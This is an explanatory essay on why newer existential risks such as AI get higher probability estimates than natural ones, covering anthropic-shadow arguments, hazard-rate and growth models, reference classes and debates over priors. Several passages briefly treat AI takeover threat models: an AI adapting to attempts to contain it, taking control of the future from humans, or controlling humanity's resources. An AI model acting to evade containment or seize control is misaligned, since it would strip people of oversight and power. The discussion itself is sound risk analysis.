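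Part of the old record may still apply to new dangers. Ord suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that humanity could have survived natural hazards either because they are rare or because people are good at living through disasters. Resilience would be some comfort about disasters of every kind, including engineered germs, whereas the rarity of large asteroids would not. Humans have survived the start and end of ice ages, for example, but those changes were between today's climate and colder ones, so they are a poor guide to extreme warming.

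### The anthropic shadow

People can examine the past only on a planet where people survived, so they would find no human extinction in their history however dangerous it was. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that it leads scientists to underestimate the risk of the worst natural catastrophes. If they are right, old risks appear less probable than new ones partly because estimates of the old ones are too low.

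The simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues has one possible catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, which has a chance P of happening in a given period and which humanity has a chance Q of surviving. Observers exist afterwards if no eruption happened, with probability 1 − P, or if one happened and people survived, with probability PQ. The share of observers with an eruption in their past is therefore PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, so an event with an even chance of happening looks 5.5 times less likely than it is. The distortion is greater for deadlier events. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on history.

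Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether such a bias could undermine their limits. They supposed that humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If the step comes by chance, with the same probability each year, the limits change by less than a factor of two, even if the step would normally take billions of years. This is because under a high extinction rate, the few lucky species to pass the step would do so very early and would look back on a short record, whereas humanity's record is long.

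The limits fail only if early observers are almost impossible, for instance because the step always takes 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found this implausible because modern behaviour appeared at very different times in different places. Artwork and advanced tools existed in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

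Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, went further and argued that there is no bias to correct. Survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors had a 1 in 10 chance of surviving. According to the shadow argument, the true chance of an eruption per period could well be one half, because survivors in such a world would typically see one eruption in eleven periods. But the chance of surviving all eleven periods in that world is only about 1 in 700, compared with 39% if the true chance of an eruption is 1 in 11. Surviving and seeing exactly one eruption is about 72 times as probable if the true chance is 1 in 11 as if it is one half, so the observed frequency is the right estimate.

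Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and knows everything the survivors know. An eruption on Earth could not have prevented the Martian from existing, so the Martian faces no anthropic shadow and would use the observed frequency. Thomas sees nothing in the survivors' evidence that should make them answer differently. By the same reasoning, the limits set by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues hold even if observers always take 200,000 years to develop. Surviving those years is evidence of a low extinction rate, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction wrongly treats part of that evidence as given. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also defends the ordinary use of historical frequencies.

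The arithmetic in this reply is convincing, but Thomas relies on the disputed principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers will ever exist. Theorists still disagree about such cases, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes another formal method for them, which counts the observer's own existence and selection as part of the evidence.

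Evidence that does not depend on human survival can partly avoid the dispute. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that mammal extinction rates, at most 1.8 per species per million years, were well within their main limits. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. The Moon's craters provide a separate record of impacts, as Ord noted to Clearer Thinking, though Ćirković and colleagues had warned that a large set of them could not yet be dated precisely. Ord described the search for an unnatural lull in the Earth's recent impacts as inconclusive.

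Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it is probably too small to explain the pattern. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) defends the effect but estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100. Multiplying Ord's asteroid estimate by 100 would give 1 in 10,000, still a thousand times lower than his estimate for AI.

The dispute matters more for particle colliders, because the reassurance from cosmic rays rests on the survival of the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues rejected this reassurance for a disaster that would leave no observers. They preferred Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom's argument that if such disasters were common, observers would probably live on a planet that formed earlier than the Earth did. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this conclusion does not follow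 from their assumptions. If observers are equally likely to evolve on a planet whenever it formed, the Earth's formation date is not evidence about the rate of disasters. On Thomas's view, Tegmark and Bostrom's argument is unnecessary, because the Earth's long survival is good evidence by itself.

### What decades of safe use would change

Aird's point that 50 safe years could justify lower estimates in 2070, without making the 2020 estimates unreasonable, follows from the formula. Someone with a uniform prior gives a new technology a 99% chance of causing a catastrophe within 100 years. After 50 safe years, the same person gives it a 66% chance (100/151) for the following 100. The prior stays the same, and the estimate falls because of the new evidence.

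With a more moderate prior, 1,000 imaginary safe years lower the estimate only slightly, from 9.1% to 8.7%. Aird, however, had in mind safe decades with several powerful technologies at once, which would also show that civilisation can withstand major changes. If ten technologies carried the same unknown risk and each went 50 years without a catastrophe, they would supply 500 safe years. The estimated risk from an eleventh technology of the same kind would then be 17% under the uniform prior, instead of 99%, and 6.2% under the more moderate prior.

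That calculation depends on how alike the technologies are. Safe decades with nuclear reactors are weak evidence about engineered germs, which can copy themselves.

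## How technological growth could make newer risks greater

The growth explanation is right only if technology raises the actual chance of a catastrophe, not just people's estimates of it. Technology could do this by increasing the harm that a single act can cause and by enabling more people to cause such harm. It could also connect the world so tightly that local failures become global, or produce systems whose behavior their makers cannot predict.

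### From destructive power to risk

Explosives show how fast the largest possible harm can grow. The heaviest conventional bombs of the Second World War exploded with the force of less than 10 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 released about 15,000 tons, and a bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961 released about 50 million, more than three thousand times as much. Nobody has tested a larger one since. Most long-range warheads in service today yield between about 90,000 and 800,000 tons, partly because accurate missiles made giant bombs unnecessary. The world's stockpile has also shrunk, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

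The price of made-to-order DNA gives a rough idea of how quickly a dangerous ability can spread. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* gives a median advertised price of $0.11 per base pair, or "letter" of the genetic code, in August 2026. *On DNA and Transistors* notes that the supplier GenScript reported a price of $0.34 for 2014. At those prices, a sequence of 10,000 base pairs, about the length of a small virus's genome, would have cost $3,400 in 2014 and $1,100 in 2026. The real fall may be smaller, since the same source suggests that $0.17 is more plausible for 2014. The price of reading DNA has fallen much faster. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at €1 million in 2007 and as little as €100 to €200 today.

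Using cheap DNA still takes skill, but Ord argued in 2024 that people with less training and simpler laboratories can repeat the latest techniques soon after they are developed, and that language models speed this up. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but as more people become able to cause one, it becomes more likely that at least one of them will want to, even if people become no more malicious. If each capable person has a one in a million chance of making an attempt in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 0.01% with 100 such people and 9.5% with 100,000.

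Global connections help determine how far a disaster spreads. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reports that Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people worldwide and cost the United States nearly 4% of its economic output. Global connections also help remedies spread. Ord pointed out that several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two.

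Precautions that would otherwise work can fail when a system behaves unpredictably. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield the equivalent of about 6 million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 million, because a form of lithium that they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Advanced AI could present a harder version of this problem because, unlike a bomb, it might adapt to attempts to contain it.

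The chance of an existential catastrophe also depends on how often people use a technology destructively or lose control of it, and on how often the resulting disaster is permanent. A weapon that doubles the chance that a war would end humanity, but halves the chance of war by deterring both sides, leaves the risk unchanged. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000, despite the enormous growth in explosive power. In 2024 he said one reason was that there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with existing arsenals to human extinction.

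### Bostrom's urn

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagined what might have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a source of electricity. Physicists did not know in advance that bombs would require rare materials and a large industrial effort, so on this view humanity was lucky.

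In the simplest mathematical version, every ball has the same independent chance, q, of being black, so the chance of surviving n draws is (1 − q)^n, as with a constant annual risk. If q is 1 in 1,000, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving 100 draws, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000. For any q above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as the number of draws grows.

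This version explains why danger accumulates, but not why newer technologies would be worse than older ones, since every ball is equally likely to be black. Drawing 100 balls a century instead of 10 would raise the risk per century from 1% to 9.5% without making any single ball more dangerous. Ord's table gives higher figures for individual new technologies, so the growth explanation works only if q itself rises. The causal steps above are reasons to expect that it might, but the urn model doesn't show how large the increase would be.

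Bostrom's own hypothesis is more conditional than the formula. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop their citizens or one another from doing great harm, and at least some people would choose to do it. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is also well below an existential catastrophe. The death of 15% of the world's population would count, as would a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could therefore still recover from a technology that Bostrom would call a black ball.

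The condition matters because q depends partly on what people do after an invention. Bostrom wrote that civilisation would need constant worldwide surveillance to be generally able to deal with a discovery that let individuals kill hundreds of millions. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts that such discoveries may be possible but rejects this remedy. One difficulty with the remedy is that a surveillance system powerful enough to stop every would-be mass murderer could also support a permanent tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe.

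### A rising hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 a year and doubles every 50 years, then after t years it is 0.0001 × 2^(t/50). Integrating the rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of a catastrophe during that period is 1 − e^(−H).

For the first century, H is 0.0001 × (50/ln 2) × (4 − 1), or about 0.0216, which gives a 2.1% chance of catastrophe. The hazard quadruples in a century, so H for the second century is four times as large, about 0.0866, and the chance rises to 8.3%. Each century's figure assumes that humanity has survived to the start of that century. The table compares this path with two others that start at the same rate.

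| Path of the hazard rate | 1st century | 2nd century | 3rd century | 4th century | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Doubles every 50 years | 2.1% | 8.3% | 29% | 75% | 100% |
| Doubles every 50 years for a century, then halves every 50 years | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 4.9% |

Humanity's long survival does not rule out the second path. On that path, the hazard halves with every 50 years back in time, so the total risk over the whole of the past is only 0.7%.

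The second and third paths are identical for the first hundred years, so someone who knew only that the hazard had doubled twice could not tell whether catastrophe was almost certain or had less than a one in twenty chance of ever happening. The growth explanation could therefore be right about why AI looks more dangerous than nuclear war, even if Dickens's extrapolation to still greater dangers is wrong.

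### When growth also buys safety

Economists have worked out conditions under which the hazard would start to fall, mainly because richer societies can afford more safety and have more to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call the resulting rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with a theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

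In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Humanity's chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the total area under the hazard curve. That chance is above zero only if X is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. In this model, if technology stops advancing while the hazard is above zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year, for example, gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Faster progress can only help, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level.

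The simple model offers no reason to expect safer levels ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore added a planner who can give up consumption in return for safety. The hazard rate becomes

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant and x is the share of feasible consumption that people actually enjoy. If x is 0.9, society gives up a tenth of what it could consume, for instance by banning a profitable but dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. Technology grows at a constant rate g, and the planner maximises expected wellbeing while giving less weight to the future than to the present.

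Two conditions are crucial. The first is that β exceeds α, which means that society could make itself safer by holding consumption constant and spending all the gains from new technology on safety. The second is that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, exceeds 1. Wellbeing then has an upper limit, so a rich society gains more from protecting its future than from consuming more.

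When both conditions hold, the planner makes no sacrifices at first, and the hazard grows at the rate αg. The planner later starts making them, and the hazard eventually falls at a rate of g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1). If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or settles above zero, so a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with g at 2% a year, α at 1, β at 2 and γ at 1.5. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year. It then rises for roughly another 25 years before it starts to fall, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. The formula gives an eventual fall of 0.4% a year, and at that rate the hazard takes about 170 years to halve. Jumping ten years ahead in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

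In the long run x falls by 1.2% a year, and two centuries at that rate would leave people with about 9% of the consumption that technology allowed. They would still be getting richer, because technology grows faster than x falls. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate of the relevant spending, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and of safety measures with other main purposes. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the data seem consistent with models in which societies increasingly favour safety as they grow richer. Still, giving up nine-tenths of consumption for safety would go far beyond anything societies have yet done.

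#### Doubts about the planner

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that an early draft treated policy as a single worldwide decision about how much danger to accept (*Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the draft). States compete, and each may gain from a technology that endangers everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also warn that poor coordination could prevent the risk from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable regardless of technological progress, so speeding up technology can make an otherwise avoidable catastrophe certain.

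The "time of perils" is the idea, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, that humanity faces a few centuries of high risk and then much lower risk if it survives. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that this is probably false. Even if it is true, humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten.

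Harris (2023) reports in *Summary* that Thorstad also objected that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model tied risk to consumption instead of technology. In the 2024 model, technology raises the hazard directly, and its authors believe the model withstands the criticism. Aschenbrenner also found in the original model that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research fall quickly.

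#### Danger from the act of invention

In Bostrom's urn, unlike the models above, the danger comes from drawing a ball rather than from living with the balls already drawn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by multiplying their hazard by the speed of technological progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1 and policy does not change, speed does not affect the total risk. Drawing the same 100 balls in 50 years instead of 100 doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, just as (1 − q)^n depends only on the number of draws. Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. If a planner adjusts policy in response, faster progress can lower the risk in a wider range of cases.

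Stopping technological growth is completely safe if all the danger comes from new inventions, but not if existing ones are dangerous. In the revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This conclusion supports neither explanation for why newer risks appear more probable, because it concerns how fast technology should advance, not how large future dangers are.

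#### Jones on AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studied a society that chooses how long to use AI. While it does, consumption grows at a rate g, but the society faces a constant risk of extinction, δ, each year. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level, and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT). The society should stop using AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ. Jones puts this value at about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer.

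If growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10. When γ is 1, society's best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk doubles to 2%, g/δ falls to 5 and the best choice is not to start.

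In this model, society can reduce the hazard only by stopping, not by investing in safety. Wealth can also make people accept more danger if it lengthens their lives. In a second version, AI carries a single immediate risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and growth of 10% a year, a society would accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the society would accept up to 29%.

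Jones's 2025 paper adds safety spending. The risk from AI over the next decade or so becomes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any safety spending, φ is the fraction that spending could remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α is how effective the spending is. In the central case, δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Jones reached this figure without giving any weight to future generations. Spending would be worth less if the initial risk were small or if money did little to reduce it.

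These models cannot show that technology has made humanity less safe, because they assume it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set α above zero to grant that progress has raised the hazard, and they take their figure of 0.1% for today's hazard from an earlier work by the economist Nicholas Stern. Jones describes the annual risks of 1% and 2% in his 2023 paper as "completely made up". The models do show that a rising hazard need not keep rising, and that whether it starts to fall depends on political choices as much as on inventions.

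### Risks nobody has discovered

Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for unforeseen anthropogenic dangers equals his estimate for engineered pandemics. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for "unknown consequences" is 33 times lower than Ord's, but it is ten times their estimate for any named risk except AI. Undiscovered dangers therefore rank near the top of both lists.

The trend cannot simply continue. In Ord's table, the probability rises a hundredfold from nuclear war to AI, and another increase of that size would give a probability of 1,000%. The trend has to flatten almost at once, but the list cannot show where.

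A 1 in 30 risk from unforeseen dangers over the century implies a higher annual risk if those dangers emerge gradually. If they become possible at a steady pace, each threatens humanity for an average of 50 years, so together they would need to carry a risk of about 1 in 1,500 for each year of exposure. Ord's figure for nuclear war is equivalent to 1 in 100,000 a year, nearly 70 times lower. The required rate would be lower if some of the unforeseen dangers already exist, as nuclear winter did before anyone thought of it.

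Stefan Schubert, commenting on Dickens's essay, suggested that few risks may be truly unknown because Ord's categories are so broad. An unforeseen way for AI to cause a catastrophe would still belong under AI. This is a good reason not to count the same danger twice, but it lowers the total risk only if the people who estimated the broad category had already allowed for surprises within it. Schubert agreed that unknown risks might remain inside the known categories.

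Dickens had considered a similar objection and tried to answer it by listing every possible kind of existential risk. He stopped after about a dozen categories, including extinction caused by molecules that disable the machinery of living cells. There were too many categories at that level of detail to list them all, and they were still too vague to assign probabilities to, so Schubert's suggestion is hard to check.

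Dickens found another counter-argument more convincing, that AI matters more than any undiscovered risk. Humans dominate the planet because of their intelligence, and a more intelligent AI could take control of the future away from them. An unknown technology might do terrible damage without changing who is in control. A powerful and friendly AI might also remove most other risks, including undiscovered ones. Dickens was not confident in this argument, because even a superintelligent AI may be unable to foresee or prevent some dangers. The argument also gives little reason to worry less about total risk, since it makes undiscovered risks less important partly by treating AI as a greater one.

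Deliberate effort could also reduce the undiscovered risks. If governments start taking existential risk seriously over the next 50 to 100 years, stronger protections may be in place before the most dangerous technologies arrive. According to Dickens, this possibility was Ord's main reason for not estimating the risk from unforeseen dangers at more than 1 in 30. The same mechanism eventually lowers the hazard rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, and in both cases it is uncertain whether rival states will cooperate.

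In a comment on the essay, Aird distinguished protective efforts that would happen anyway, for instance because governments respond to other events, from those that will happen only if people find arguments like Dickens's persuasive. Only the efforts that would happen anyway are a reason to worry less now, because the others depend on people taking undiscovered risks seriously. If people dismissed those risks because they expected such efforts to keep them small, the efforts would not happen.

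## How the choice of prior can make a new risk look large

A technology with no survival record provides little evidence for updating a prior, so an estimate of its risk tends to stay near that prior. Bayes's rule updates a prior by converting it to odds and multiplying them by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose one person starts with a 50% chance that a technology will destroy humanity and another starts with 0.1%. If both accept a set of arguments for this risk with a Bayes factor of 5, their estimates rise to 83% and 0.5%. If they instead had very strong evidence of safety, with a Bayes factor of 1 in 100,000, their estimates would fall to 0.001% and 0.000001%, both very low. A careless prior therefore does little harm when the evidence is as good as it is for asteroids, but it can largely determine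 the estimate for AI.

Disagreements about priors are also hard to settle by argument. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists and superforecasters spent four months trying to persuade each other, but Karger and colleagues report that neither group materially changed the other's views. Participants' track records didn't show which prior was better either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

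### Where the first number comes from

Some people default to even odds on a yes-or-no question they know nothing about. Health surveys that ask for probabilities get many answers of exactly 50%, though fewer when respondents mark a point on a visual scale. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, suspects that some people who worry about AI also start near 50%. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he notes that they sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. The question makes sense only to someone who starts with a high probability and needs evidence to lower it. Garfinkel starts with a low probability and expects others to give him reasons to raise it.

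A high prior can be based on information about the danger rather than on ignorance. One commenter on Garfinkel's post thought 50% might be reasonable for AI because people may soon build systems more powerful than themselves. That reason supports the technological growth explanation, though it doesn't show how often such power would lead to catastrophe.

People choose other initial estimates to avoid seeming overconfident. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower. Ed wrongly assumes that an event he knows little about must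 have at least a 1 in 20 chance of happening.

The same habit appears in writing about existential risk. titotal quotes a claim from a forum post on asteroid deflection that it would be overconfident to put the chance of someone deliberately steering an asteroid into the Earth this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal replied that very few people would want to do this, that they would need help from dozens or hundreds of others, and that the Earth is hard to hit. These points require no expertise in asteroids, so someone who knows very little about a subject can still have good reason to give a tiny probability.

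People also adopt other people's estimates. titotal describes how a prominent thinker might guess 5% for a new danger such as mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. Others defer to that figure, and it becomes the moderate view. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate view instead. A survey of the group would then show strong agreement, although only one person had made an estimate.

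Even slight deference to people who believe in a risk can greatly raise a sceptic's estimate of it. Anders Sandberg's *Thinking long-term, vast and slow* uses the example of somebody summoning an army of demons. A sceptic might give this a one in a trillion chance, but some people firmly believe in dangerous demons, and they might know something the sceptic doesn't. If the sceptic moves 1% of the way toward people who are certain, the estimate rises to about 1%. Sandberg suggests examining why the believers believe, and looking for the smaller incidents that should occur if they were right, such as successful summonings caught on film, of which there are none so far.

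### Percentages and "1 in X"

The way an interviewer asks for a probability can greatly change the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers first gave ten examples of probabilities, many of them very low, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the medians given as percentages.

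titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain guess to stay close to whatever number a person has just seen or has in mind. People mostly meet percentages between 1 and 100, whereas "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind. But the follow-up changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it cannot show which of them mattered more. Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about this, and one suggested separating the two effects by giving the rare examples as percentages, or by giving only common events, such as the roll of a die, as odds.

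*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that percentages become awkward below 1%, where they need decimals. It also warns that readers comparing "1 in X" figures may think a larger X means a larger probability, and so judge 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500.

The lower answers are probably too low. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes is less than a tenth of Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone, which rests on much better evidence than a survey. That doesn't make 5% right, however. The experiment shows that most respondents had no stable number in mind.

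An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousandth as large as the one among the public would cut an estimate by a factor of several hundred. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by a factor of 1,000, it would become about 1 in 260,000.

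The choice of scale cannot by itself explain how people ranked the risks. Their estimates were far lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages, but AI's median changed little relative to the median for all causes, rising from two-fifths of it to half. A percentage scale would make new risks look larger relative to old ones only if it inflated every first guess and people then had data to correct their guesses about the old risks.

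### What counts as a similar case

A more disciplined way to choose a prior is to find a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the new one, and see how often they ended badly. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this for the chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he weighted them. The table gives his results for a 50-year period.

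| Reference class | What he measured | Weighted average | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Chance that a threat such as an asteroid, supernova or biological attack kills everyone | 0.005% | 0.06% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 59% |
| Past technologies | Chance of extinction from an invention that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
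| New intelligent species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 6.7% | 67% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to new species and the second most to known threats, which are at opposite ends of the table.

Estimates also differ within the classes, depending on which species count as intelligent. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out shortly after humans arrived. If only humans count, the starting figure is 50%. If all eight living species of great ape count, the average is about 6% per species, because Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaged over some 450 primate species, the same extinctions give a figure of 0.1%.

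The estimate for past technologies also depends on a prior, because no invention has yet caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff used a prior that favours very low and very high rates over middling ones. After n inventions that have not caused extinction, it gives the next a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of doing so, which is 6.25% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 80. The estimate therefore depends on which old inventions one judges to have once seemed threatening enough to count.

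A long list of cases doesn't help much if all of them are far smaller than an extinction. titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which death tolls closely followed a mathematical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span only about a factor of a thousand, and the extension covers another factor of ten million. If the curve bends down slightly, the chance could be a thousand times lower. The estimate also assumes that future attackers will have the same abilities as past ones, which is false if the growth explanation is right.

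Choosing a class can thus amount to choosing between the two explanations. Someone who groups AI with asteroids and supernovae assumes that it resembles dangers already known to be small, while someone who groups it with the arrival of humans assumes that it will be powerful enough to displace whoever was there before. Freitas-Groff offers his figures as a starting point and says they give a reason for concern about AI that does not rely on speculation. That is a fair use of them, since even his lowest overall figure, 1 in 10,000, is a hundred times Ord's estimate for asteroids. The figures cannot settle whether Ord's 1 in 10 for AI is too high, partly because Ord also counted a permanent loss of control. Freitas-Groff's averages for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control were about 16 to 26%, much higher than his averages for extinction.

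### MacAskill and Ord on the right prior

MacAskill's case for a low base rate, which Dickens answered in 2020, starts from the number of people who will ever live. In the later, published version, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill asks whether people today are among the most influential ever, meaning able to do an exceptional amount of good with a given amount of resources. If n people will ever live, the prior chance of being among the m most influential is m/n. With a hundred trillion people, the chance of being among the top million is 1 in 100 million.

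Raising that to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. According to MacAskill, a clinical trial that barely meets the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3. The arguments that this century is uniquely dangerous are informal and mostly concern events that have not happened, so he doubted that they could be millions of times stronger evidence than such a trial.

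MacAskill also thought that people who conclude they live at the most important moment in history should suspect an error in their reasoning, just as the most likely explanation for a pack of cards dealt in perfect order is that nobody shuffled it. In an earlier version, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he added that people often overestimate the danger of new technologies, such as trains, bicycles and nuclear power. This is close to the estimation explanation, but a list of false alarms is weak evidence without a matching list of dangers that people missed.

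In a comment on the earlier version, Ord replied that MacAskill had chosen the wrong kind of prior. He argued that an existential catastrophe can happen only once, with an early one ruling out any later ones, so the chance of it first occurring in a given century should decline over time instead of being spread evenly over a vast future. Ord applied Laplace's rule of succession to humanity's 2,000 centuries and got a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for the next century. A similar prior that he preferred gave about 1 in 4,000. Both are far higher than the 1 in 100,000 that MacAskill had suggested at the time.

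Ord then measured history in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century makes up a much larger share of history when counted this way. With this measure, his two priors gave 5% and 2.5%. Counting lives makes sense for dangers that people create, since more people means more inventors and potential attackers, but not for asteroids, which do not strike more often when the population grows.

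MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule would give the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were certain to follow. With only three people, the chances of each being the most influential would add up to three-quarters, although one of them must be. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for such superlatives when the total population was known. He meant it for events like extinction, where one occurrence prevents another. He also objected that MacAskill's prior implied almost no chance of extinction in the next century.

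MacAskill and Ord were partly answering different questions. MacAskill asked whether people today are exceptionally influential within an enormous future, while Ord asked whether a decisive event will happen this century. A table of existential risks concerns Ord's question. Someone could accept MacAskill's prior and still expect a catastrophe soon if they gave up the belief that humanity has an enormous future. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) found MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous and criticised his arguments. *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential* called his main argument deeply flawed.

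Ord's formula can take account of Dickens's objection that modern technology makes most of history a poor guide. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 102 chance of catastrophe in the next century if we count only the hundred or so centuries since farming began, and 1 in 4 if we count only the two or so since the Industrial Revolution. Dickens was right that the earlier centuries provide little evidence about engineered germs, but dropping them raises the estimate without making it better informed. MacAskill had made a related complaint about Ord's approach, that the answer depends heavily on when the count begins.

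### Garfinkel's version, in which nobody errs

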